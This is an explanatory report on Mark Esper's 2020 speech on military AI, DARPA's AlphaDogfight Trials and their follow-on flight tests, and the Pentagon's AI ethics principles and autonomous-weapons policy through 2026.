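# Mark Esper's September 2020 speech on military AI and the AI Partnership for Defense

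## What did Esper say, and in what setting?

On 9 September 2020 Mark Esper, then the US secretary of defense, spoke about artificial intelligence at the Pentagon's first symposium on the subject, which was held online. Esper argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and Russia in military AI, that it would behave more ethically than they did while doing so, and that allied militaries should join the effort. He also mentioned an AI's recent win over an Air Force pilot in a simulated dogfight, and he announced the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for friendly militaries. The Partnership first met on 15 and 16 September, and that meeting is confused with the symposium in some accounts.

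The event was hosted by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to speed the military's use of AI. The JAIC's *Making AI Real*, a blog post about the first of the two days, reports an audience of over 3,000 and more than 100 exhibition booths. Nand Mulchandani, the center's acting director, opened the event by asking attendees to plant "AI victory gardens". The post uses the word "keynote" only for General John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and lists Esper fourth, while the Washington Examiner's *'We must stay ahead'* describes Esper's talk as "short keynote remarks". The label matters little, but it is slightly inaccurate to say that Esper opened the event.

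Esper graduated from West Point, served with the 101st Airborne Division in the 1991 Gulf War, worked in Congress and spent years as a senior executive at the arms maker Raytheon, according to his host's introduction at a Council on Foreign Relations event. He became Army secretary in 2017 and defense secretary in July 2019.

### The office behind the symposium

The Pentagon created the JAIC with a memo of 27 June 2018, placing it under the department's chief information officer and directing it to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the center's history from there. By the time of the symposium, the center had more than 200 people. Its budget had tripled in a year, from $89 million to $268 million, according to Dana Deasy, then the chief information officer,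 who spoke on the second day (*DOD CIO Remarks at DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*).

Most of what the JAIC had produced with the money had little to do with combat. Deasy cited a program that predicts engine trouble in Black Hawk helicopters, language software that checks memos for consistency, and a dashboard that helped the National Guard manage supplies during the pandemic. Mulchandani told the Washington Examiner that week that "very few real AI-based systems" were in use on the battlefield, and that some that looked autonomous, like the Reaper drone, were flown remotely by human pilots.

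The JAIC no longer exists under that name. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the center in 2022. Hicks wanted the office to have more influence, and it reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 a later deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved it under the department's head of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion", though supporters said it would tie research more closely to use in the field.

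On 13 November 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The department said that existing programs and partnerships would continue, but the public can see less of them. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website lists only two of its officials and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs its best-known program.

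### The speech, step by step

Esper argued that whoever adopts a great new technology first wins a lasting military advantage. He said that AI is such a technology and that China and Russia want it for bad ends, so the United States must lead. Because it would lead responsibly, he reasoned, allies would prefer it as a partner, and those alliances would increase its lead. He supported some steps in this argument much better than others.

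Esper said in *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition* that early adopters of a once-in-a-generation technology often gain "a decisive advantage on the battlefield" that lasts for years. His only example was a vivid one that he had seen firsthand: Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, in which American smart bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation helped wreck Iraqi forces and their Soviet equipment. Iraq was a far weaker opponent than China or Russia, so its defeat can't show how much of the American margin of victory came from having the technology first. Esper didn't mention any case in which an early adopter lost its edge.

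He set this in "today's era of great power competition", Washington's shorthand for the main idea of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, released the strategy's public summary on 19 January 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the National Defense Strategy* (2018) declared that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism" was now the primary concern. It named China and Russia as "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to remake the international order to suit their own authoritarian systems. The summary lists AI alongside robotics, directed energy, hypersonics and biotechnology. Esper ranked AI higher, saying it was "in a league of its own" because it could change everything from the back office to the front lines.

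Esper then spent about a fifth of the speech on two rivals, Russia and China. On Russia, he quoted President Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would be "ruler of the world", recalled a Russian strike on Ukrainian forces, and listed autonomous vehicles, aircraft and submarines that Moscow had announced. On China, he cited its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, drones that Chinese manufacturers advertise as able to strike on their own, and, at greatest length, the surveillance of Uighurs and of protesters in Hong Kong. Much of this was declared ambitions, sellers' claims and predictions that begin with "we expect". The strike on Ukrainian forces was the only battle in this part of the speech, and Esper said it involved drones, cyberattacks and artillery but did not mention AI. The Washington Examiner nonetheless reported him as saying that Moscow had used AI there.

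Esper then turned to American values and said the contrast with China "couldn't be clearer". The two sides of his comparison did not quite match, since his strongest material on China concerned domestic policing and his material on the United States concerned military policy. He started with the five ethical principles the department had adopted in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. He then described what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, the policies, staff and tests that are supposed to put the principles into practice. He mentioned a new committee to spread "a culture of AI ethics", a nine-week course for people who build and deliver AI, and a six-week pilot course for more than 80 acquisition staff, due to start in October.

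The courses and committee Esper described are the easiest part of the speech to check, but they are inputs, and he gave no example of a system that the principles had changed or stopped. Esper said the course for acquisition staff was to teach them how to apply AI and data science, which is different from teaching them ethics.

Esper then turned to allies, saying the JAIC would launch the AI Partnership for Defense "next week" with military and defense organizations from more than ten nations. It would start with how to build ethical principles into AI development, then move on to sharing data, developing systems together and interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to share data and operate as one. Esper linked good conduct to strength by saying the principles would help make the United States the "global security partner of choice", a phrase he used twice. That may be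 right, but he named no ally that had chosen American systems or partnership with the United States because of AI ethics, and the Partnership had yet to meet. A day later, Deasy added only that the work on the principles had "gained the attention of our international partners".

Esper reached the dogfight only after all this and some paragraphs on the JAIC's achievements, and he gave it three sentences. He said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had just run its "third and final F-16 combat simulation" between an AI and an experienced pilot, that the AI's "resounding victory" showed that algorithms could outperform people "in virtual dogfights", and that a contest between full-scale aircraft would follow in 2024. He never called the event the AlphaDogfight Trials, as it is now known. His claim about the result was fairly careful, since he limited it to virtual dogfights. His introduction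 was less careful, because it presented a simulator match as an example of machine learning's "tectonic impact" on future war.

Esper immediately added a reassurance that AI's part in American lethality was "to support human decision-makers, not replace them". That fits awkwardly with the simulator example, in which the AI had replaced the pilot of its own aircraft. His next two examples were automated chemistry, for making medicines and rocket propellant, and a DARPA contest in sharing radio spectrum. They do little to clarify the point, because neither involves a decision to fire. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Esper had just warned about Chinese drones that roughly fit this definition, but he did not say whether the United States would build such weapons itself, or which rule would keep the human in charge.

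In the last step of his argument, Esper said that the government once paid for most of the research behind its important military hardware, but that the private sector now leads in software and the Pentagon must be "fast followers" of it. This seems to conflict with his opening claim that advantage goes to whoever is first. The two claims are compatible if the race is to adopt AI while invention happens elsewhere, which is how Mulchandani put it to the Washington Examiner. But then rivals can buy much of the same technology. The Department of Defense had warned in 2018 that competitors would also get technology that came from the commercial sector, and that this could erode America's customary superiority. Desert Storm is a poor guide to that situation because stealth aircraft were never sold on the open market.

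Army Colonel Brad Boyd, who ran the JAIC's work on joint warfighting, gave the same newspaper what is probably a better version of the argument. He said that any particular algorithm would be "obsolete in a year" and that "all the unsexy stuff" would decide the matter, meaning the data and computing infrastructure that lets a military keep swapping in new algorithms. On this view, a military can hold a lasting lead, but a victory in a simulator doesn't show which military has it.

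### An older argument with new examples

Esper had made nearly all of this case before DARPA's pilot lost. *America is in an AI fight for its life* (Wood, 2019) quotes him as saying at his confirmation hearing in July 2019 that whoever mastered AI first would "dominate on the battlefield for many, many, many years". On 5 November 2019 he set out the argument in full for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government on AI. Judging by the military's video, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (DVIDS, 2019), the session lasted about 26 minutes, including questions.

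Much of the 2020 speech is a trimmed version of Esper's 2019 address, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Both include the Desert Storm story, the strike in Ukraine, the Chinese drones and the "21st century surveillance state". In 2019 Esper said the first nation to harness AI "will have" a decisive advantage, while in 2020 he said early adopters "often" had one. The 2019 address also said that America's adversaries "took note" after Desert Storm, worked to catch up, and by 2014 had surprised the world with how far they had come. By his own account, then, the American lead of 1991 had shrunk within about 23 years. The 2020 speech left out the part about catching up but kept the Ukrainian episode.

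Esper also described the roles of people and machines more concretely in 2019 than anywhere in the later speech. He imagined a tank whose AI scans the horizon, tells a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle within milliseconds and swings the gun around, after which "the man in the loop" decides whether to pull the trigger. The example shows how little might be left for the human to do. The September 2020 speech added the adopted principles (still in draft ten months before), the training courses, the Partnership and the simulated dogfight, which illustrated a conclusion Esper already held.

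News coverage could easily leave the opposite impression. The Washington Examiner led with the virtual dogfight. *Esper Says Artificial Intelligence Will Change the Battlefield* (Garamone, 2020), by the Pentagon's own reporter, concentrated on the rivalry. The version that US Indo-Pacific Command carries mentions neither the dogfight nor the Partnership. The JAIC also left both out of its summary of the talk.

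President Trump fired Esper by tweet on 9 November 2020, exactly two months after the speech (Sink, 2020, *Trump fires defense secretary, hinting at post-election purge*). Nothing reported so far links the firing to AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mark Esper 'terminated' as secretary of defense in Trump tweet* points to Trump's doubts about Esper's loyalty and their quarrel over using troops during the unrest of June 2020. His firing left his successors responsible for the wider ethics training, the larger Partnership and the 2024 contest.

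Esper has kept to this theme since then, with more stress on speed. In a 2021 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready by 2025", for defense spending to grow by 3 to 5 percent a year in real terms, and for cuts to old weapons. This time he named the AlphaDogfight Trials. "We need to get there first and then we need to dominate that space," he told an interviewer in Semafor's *Ex-Pentagon chief* (2023), adding that other Western democracies should be part of it. In the Military Times' *America's Future Advantage Depends on Quick Adoption of Advanced Tech* (2024), he wrote that the Pentagon should be willing to deploy needed systems "even when one's confidence level is less than 100%", while still keeping to the 2020 principles. He did not explain how a commander should balance the two. Esper has also co-chaired two commissions at the Atlantic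 Council, a Washington think tank. The first reported in January 2024 and made ten recommendations for getting new technology into the military faster. The second produced the report by McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025), *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*. Esper has a stake in these questions, since Air Force Times identifies him as a partner and board member at Red Cell Partners, a venture firm that invests in AI. He still chaired its national security practice in March 2026, when Axios' *I don't think it's near an end any time soon* (2026) quoted him on the war with Iran.

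## What did the AlphaDogfight Trials show, and did the promised contest between real aircraft take place?

The simulated dogfight in Esper's speech was the last event of a contest that had run for almost a year. DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which aims to build pilots' trust in AI by having it fly close-range air combat, first in simulation, then on small drones and finally on full-size jets. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest from the organizers' side. They worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator.

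DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from large arms makers such as Lockheed Martin to a firm of four people. The first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, matched the teams' AI pilots, or agents, against opponents that APL had programmed. At the first trial the agents struggled just to fly the aircraft, according to *DARPA*, an Aviation Week article on the final. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran ACE, said that by the second trial the agents' flying looked to pilots a lot like basic fighter maneuvers.

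The pandemic forced the third trial online, and DARPA streamed it from 18 to 20 August 2020. The agents fought APL's software on the first day and one another on the second. On the third day the top four competed in a knockout round, and Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and then Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. Heron's agent then won 5–0 against an F-16 pilot whom DARPA identified only by the call sign Banger, with each fight beginning from an even starting position. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

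Esper called this the third and final simulation between an AI and an experienced pilot, but the first two trials had matched software only against software. Lockheed's agent, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, a result that would have helped Esper's case but that he left out. Its developers, Pope, Ide and colleagues, report the result in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

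### How the agents learned to fight

Both finalists used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Fifty times per simulated second, Lockheed's agent received the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, along with details of its own aircraft, such as thrust. It then output an action, which consisted of settings for the throttle and each of the main control surfaces.

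The simulator rewarded damage. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead, inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, so it fell from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000. An agent won if its opponent's health reached zero or its opponent dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither happened within five minutes, the fight was a draw.

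An untrained agent almost never gets the cone onto its target, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as pointing the nose at the opponent or closing in from behind. They used different mixtures of these rewards to train three policies (rules that turn states into actions). One maneuvered for a safe position behind the opponent, and the other two went for shots from any side, one more aggressively than the other. Ten times a second, a fourth policy chose which of the three to use. The training method also rewarded some randomness, so that the agent kept trying new moves.

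The agent's practice opponents got harder as it improved. It started against simple scripted opponents, and once it was winning more than half its fights, it also faced earlier versions of itself and imitations of rival teams' agents. It fought most often against the opponents that were still hard for it to beat. APL trained its best agents in much the same way, freezing a copy of each new version that won often enough and adding it to the pool of opponents. Heron told Aviation Week that its agent had fought billions of dogfights against a league of 102 others in about five weeks of training.

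To let the agent practice shooting more, Pope and colleagues gave the aircraft ten times their normal health during part of the training, and they never showed the agent how much health its opponent had left. They suspect that these shortcuts taught it to break off for a better position when a little more damage would have won, which is how it lost several fights to Heron. They also found that the same network's outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics chips. Over a whole fight, the differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss, so they cut off the extra decimal places.

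### How much does a 5–0 win prove?

Esper called the result a "resounding victory". If the agent and the pilot had been equally good and the rounds independent, the agent would have had a 1 in 32 chance, about 3%, of winning all five. Five straight wins have at least a 5% chance of happening only if the agent's true win rate is at least about 55%, so the score alone shows, at 95% confidence, that the agent was somewhat better than the pilot. A stricter, two-sided calculation puts the lower limit at 48%, which doesn't quite rule out an even match.

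The rounds were not really independent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Banger survived longer in each successive round. The rules let him adapt during the event but stopped the agents from learning, which should have helped him. A bigger weakness is that Heron's agent faced only one pilot, who may not have been typical.

Banger, the human pilot, never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. That is better evidence than the score of how decisively the agent won. Together with Lockheed's separate 5–0, it makes "resounding" a fair word for the agent's win in the simulator.

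Javorsek himself spoke of a "limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The fights were one against one, with guns and no missiles, and the simulation represented the gun only as a cone. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that using the cone meant they didn't have to teach the agent when to fire.

The simulator's most important omission was probably uncertainty about the opponent. It gave each agent exact data on both aircraft, without the noise of real sensors, and DeMay and colleagues concede that this was unrealistic. A former F-16 pilot complained in Breaking Defense (2020) that the machine never had to "look outside" to find Banger or judge his speed. Banger's headset did show him the distance and closing speed, and an icon pointed to the enemy when it was out of view. But he had to read all this while flying, and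 the agent's great strength, its aim, depended on knowing exactly where the target was.

The simulator also did not enforce training rules that bar pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and from firing their guns nearly head-on. Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. Neither rule would apply in a real war, but Banger said his training had made him reluctant to fly that way and that the AI exploited this. The Center for Public Integrity pointed out that the distance rule also has a combat purpose, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Heron's agent might have lost its own aircraft this way in some of its simulated kills.

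One omission favored the human, since Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the g-forces of hard turns. DARPA officials disagreed about how much all this mattered. As the final opened, acting deputy director David Honey said the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Javorsek said that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat jet like the F-16 and would most likely end up in an uncrewed aircraft.

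### From the simulator to the X-62A

On the day Esper forecast a "real-world competition" for 2024, DARPA's spokesman declined to call the coming flights a competition and spoke of "live field experiments" in human-machine teaming, according to Breaking Defense's *AI To Fly In Dogfight Tests By 2024*. The agency planned one-against-one dogfights for January to March 2023, two-against-one for that summer and two-against-two for the end of the year. (Host, in *Pentagon plans AI dogfight competition with full-scale aircraft starting in late 2022*, puts the last of these in late 2024, perhaps because the US fiscal year starts in October.)

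The flights began in December 2022, when machine-learning agents first controlled the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used for testing at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The Air Force and DARPA disclosed this in April 2024, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes it as the first such test in the air. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in total and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, but ACE's manager told reporters that the 21 flights came before the dogfights. Engineers could load a revised agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after takeoff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

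Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, but they never had to during the dogfights. The teams started with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is about twenty times the distance of Heron's closest passes in the simulator. The agents also had to follow training rules and respect the limits of the airframe, so the flights imposed several constraints that the 2020 contest had lacked and ruled out winning by nearly ramming the opponent.

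Who won is still unclear. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, refused to give the results because they were classified. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, as saying in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Kendall was describing a DARPA briefing, and he didn't say whether the wins came in the air or in simulation. On 2 May 2024 he rode in the X-62A while it fought a human pilot. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating people. Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill* gives Kendall's own, more modest impression that the AI was about as good as very experienced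 pilots.

These remarks suggest that the AI was at least competitive, but they don't give the number of wins and losses. Chinese military researchers have been more open about a smaller test. According to FLYING's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*, they reported that an AI beat a human in a real dogfight, although both aircraft were small drones and the human flew from the ground.

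Esper was right about the harder part of his forecast. AI flew a full-size fighter against a human-piloted one before 2024, though about half a year later than DARPA had planned, and the flights continued into 2024. The "competition" did not happen in any form the public could check. No scored contest like the one in August 2020 was announced, and the April 2024 disclosures do not mention the planned fights between teams of aircraft.

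### Does the AI support the pilot or replace one?

DARPA's plan for ACE gave a definite meaning to Esper's promise that AI would only support human decision-makers. The AI would fly the dogfight and make the second-by-second decisions, while the pilot on board made the larger ones as a "battle manager" directing several aircraft at once.

Kendall said of the second-by-second part, in the same December 2023 discussion, that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose." People could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene, he argued, because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and an AI needs a microsecond. This probably overstates the role of speed, at least for the 2020 contest. Heron's agent won while issuing only about ten commands a second, and its developers credited its smooth control and precise aim. If speed isn't the whole explanation, humans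 may have more room to intervene than Kendall allowed, especially in slower engagements at long range.

The Air Force has meanwhile invested in uncrewed aircraft, as Javorsek expected. Kendall said ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, which are drones meant to fight alongside piloted jets. In 2024 the service expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade. The drones have no pilot on board to take over from the AI, so supervision has to come from elsewhere.

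Kendall, by then out of office, returned to the subject at a Mitchell Institute discussion in July 2026, arguing that machines can outperform human operators in some situations. Stassis (2026) took the headline of *'Let the AI do it'* from his advice. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that he also said simulations and exercises would be key to getting operators to trust the new drones. ACE had started from the same idea six years earlier.

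Kendall's position fits Esper's promise only on a loose reading of "support", in which people choose the mission and watch while the AI fights. Most listeners in 2020 would instead have pictured a person making each decision with a machine's help. The 2020 trials can't settle which arrangement is safer, because no human or AI in them had to decide whether to fire. US policy on autonomous weapons governs whether an AI may make that decision alone.

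Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports experts' warnings that the military must prepare for fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may not operate under the same oversight. A force that expects such opponents has a reason to supervise its own agents less closely. But Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to get leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents.

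## Did the contrast with Russia and China hold up?

Fear of opponents who put fewer limits on their AI was already central to Esper's 2020 speech. He contrasted Russian and Chinese programs with an American promise to use AI responsibly. His description of the programs was mostly accurate. The promise was real, but the Defense Department has kept only part of it and has since changed what it means by responsible AI.

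### Russia's robots

Esper quoted Putin correctly. In the same September 2017 remarks to students, Putin added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it does with nuclear technology. Esper left that out and inferred that Putin wanted to "chip away at the sovereignty of others". Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports Esper's reading of Putin's aims, but it offers little evidence about Russian AI.

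The ground vehicles on Esper's list are the easiest of the Russian systems to check. The best known was the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, which Russia had tested in Syria. In 2018, two years before the speech, a Russian military researcher publicly reported that its operators had lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. They had to stay within a few hundred meters of it, and its sensors and gun worked poorly while it was moving. Operators steered it by remote control, so even a working Uran-9 would have been weak evidence of autonomy.

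Esper expected Russia to use AI-enabled systems in future combat zones. It probably has, but the heavy robots have hardly mattered in Ukraine. In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down an Okhotnik, a large stealth drone that first flew in 2019, over Ukraine, apparently because the drone's operators had lost control of it. Ukrainian military intelligence says a much smaller Russian attack drone, the V2U, uses computer vision to find and choose targets by itself. If that account is right, Russia has used an autonomous weapon built around commercial computing parts in combat.

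### China's drones and cameras

Esper was right that China had declared a goal for 2030. A 2017 government plan called for the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by that year. As of May 2026, China was still about 6 to 12 months behind, according to a speaker before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026).

Esper said only that the makers of Chinese drones "claim" the aircraft can carry out lethal strikes. He named no company, but the description fits the Blowfish, a small armed helicopter drone from the firm Ziyan. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), by Gregory Allen, who later joined the JAIC, quoted Ziyan's sales material, which advertised that the drone could autonomously perform missions including "targeted precision strikes". A drone could fit that description by flying to coordinates that a person had entered and firing there, without choosing any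 target. No public test in 2020 showed that the Blowfish could do more, and there is still no confirmed case of one selecting and attacking a target in combat.

The stealth drones were less advanced than the word "export" suggests. A state-owned company had shown one of them, the CH-7, at a 2018 air show, but only as a model.

The evidence for Esper's contrast was strongest on surveillance. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, the Uighurs' home region. The app fed a system that collected data on residents and flagged people for investigation over lawful behavior, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding their neighbors. The evidence on Hong Kong was weaker. Police there had access to facial recognition software but had not confirmed using it on protesters. Hong Kong had also had a privacy law since 1996,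 so "unencumbered by privacy laws" was wrong as a description of the law, however little that law restrained the police.

### What the five principles require

Esper set the department's five AI ethical principles against all this. In plain terms, they are:

- Responsible: people use judgment and care, and remain answerable for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, such as a recognition system that makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others.
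- Traceable: the staff involved understand how a system works and can inspect its data sources, design and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers design systems so that people can detect unintended behavior and switch them off.

Much depends on what "appropriate" means. Mobility Engineering's *DOD Plans for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* reprints the official text, which asks staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". American Grit, an opinion site, asked for a practical example of what that would mean "in regards to killer AI". The question was reasonable because none of the five principles requires a person to approve an attack.

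Esper's claim that the department was the first military in the world to adopt such principles holds up if "adopt" means formal adoption. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, compared the policies of six American allies and found that the United States was still the only country to have adopted ethical principles for AI in defense, a year and a half after the department adopted its own. France and Australia had the most developed views among the allies, but these were not necessarily official policy. The study left out allies such as Japan and South Korea, which had published nothing on the subject. The department has kept using the claim, for example in CDAO's *Responsible AI*.

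### The rule on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are covered by a separate, older rule, Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. As Stanley-Lockman points out, the directive let the department develop its AI principles separately from its policy on autonomous weapons. Most allies had no comparable policy to start from.

The directive regulates these weapons but does not ban them. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can come before the launch, when a commander decides where and when to use the weapon, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before the military fields it. Some types are exempt, including human-supervised weapons that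 defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

Esper's promise that AI would support human decision-makers and not replace them was stricter than the department's own policy. The 2012 version of the directive, in force when he spoke, let the United States build the kind of weapon he accused Chinese companies of selling, as long as senior officials approved.

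The directive may soon change again. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the secretary to issue an updated version, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need an update. There was no general agreement at the time on what "autonomous weapons" means.

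### Was it a fair comparison?

Esper compared American principles with Russian and Chinese weapons and with Chinese policing, which the principles don't cover. If he had compared Chinese policing with American policing, the United States would very likely still have looked much better, but the Pentagon could have taken little credit for it.

The contrast would have been less favorable to the United States if Esper had compared weapons with weapons. He celebrated the AI's dogfight win in the same speech, and the American effort has grown a great deal since. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that two months later the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

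The governments' stated positions were also closer than Esper suggested. At United Nations talks in April 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined these as weapons that killed indiscriminately and that nobody could stop once they had started, so hardly any real weapon would qualify. In a December 2021 position paper, China called for human control over weapon systems and for people to be able to suspend them at any time, which is close to what the Pentagon means by "governable". Russia opposed a new treaty, said existing humanitarian law was enough, and wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep humans in control. The United States also opposed a treaty in 2020, which put it closer to Russia than to China on that question.

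There is still a good case for Esper's contrast, because published principles give outsiders a standard to hold a government to. This matters more when the outsiders have the power to investigate. Congress can call officials to testify and send auditors into the Pentagon, and American newspapers can print what the auditors find. China and Russia have no comparable public audit of military AI. Most of what we know about the Pentagon's shortcomings comes from official American documents, which supports Esper's contrast even when the findings embarrass the department.

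### Putting the principles into practice

The most useful of these documents is *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. It describes how the department turned five principles into specific tasks. A 2021 memorandum set out six broad tenets, covering matters such as governance, and a 2022 plan divided them into 64 lines of effort, each assigned to a particular office. The lines of effort included the tools and procedures that staff would need to apply the principles at every stage of a system's life.

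Of those 64 efforts, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the plan appeared. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports GAO's finding that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February. The ten posts included an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. The department's main working group on the subject did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

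Work on the principles had slowed well before Hegseth took office, so the present leadership is not to blame for all of this. The working group stopped meeting in late 2024, before the change of administration. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that two of the documents meant to define who was responsible for AI were still drafts that June.

GAO also asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, four had not identified operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects out of at least 378 don't show how common these gaps are. One Air Force answer was that commercial models did not reveal enough about their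 data or algorithms. The "traceable" principle is hard to satisfy when a product's maker keeps its workings secret, and this problem will probably spread because the department is buying more of these products.

The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the working group a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, and the department published it on its website three days later. In the memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he told staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. In that sentence, he treated the ranking as settled for military AI in general and did not distinguish software that drafts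 memos from software that helps choose targets.

Hegseth also redefined "Responsible AI." Under the new strategy, the department must avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" and use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A new board can waive requirements that don't come from a statute, and the list of obstacles to remove includes testing and certification. On a plain reading, the board could also waive the five principles and Directive 3000.09, since both are department policy rather than law.

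In his 12 January speech, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth went further and declared, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". "Equitable" is the department's word for one of the five principles. The 2020 text is about unintended bias, which can be an ordinary engineering fault, but Hegseth presented it as a matter of social justice. If a system is worse at recognizing civilians in one kind of clothing than in another, the military has good reason to fix it.

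Nevertheless, the 2020 principles appear to remain formally in force. Hegseth's memorandum neither names nor rescinds them, and nine months later GAO still defined Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. Congress has added some legal support. According to Lawfare, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the department to create a framework for assessing AI that covers "compliance with ethical principles", and increases congressional oversight of autonomous weapons. But Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memorandum, so they will probably follow it where it conflicts with the principles.

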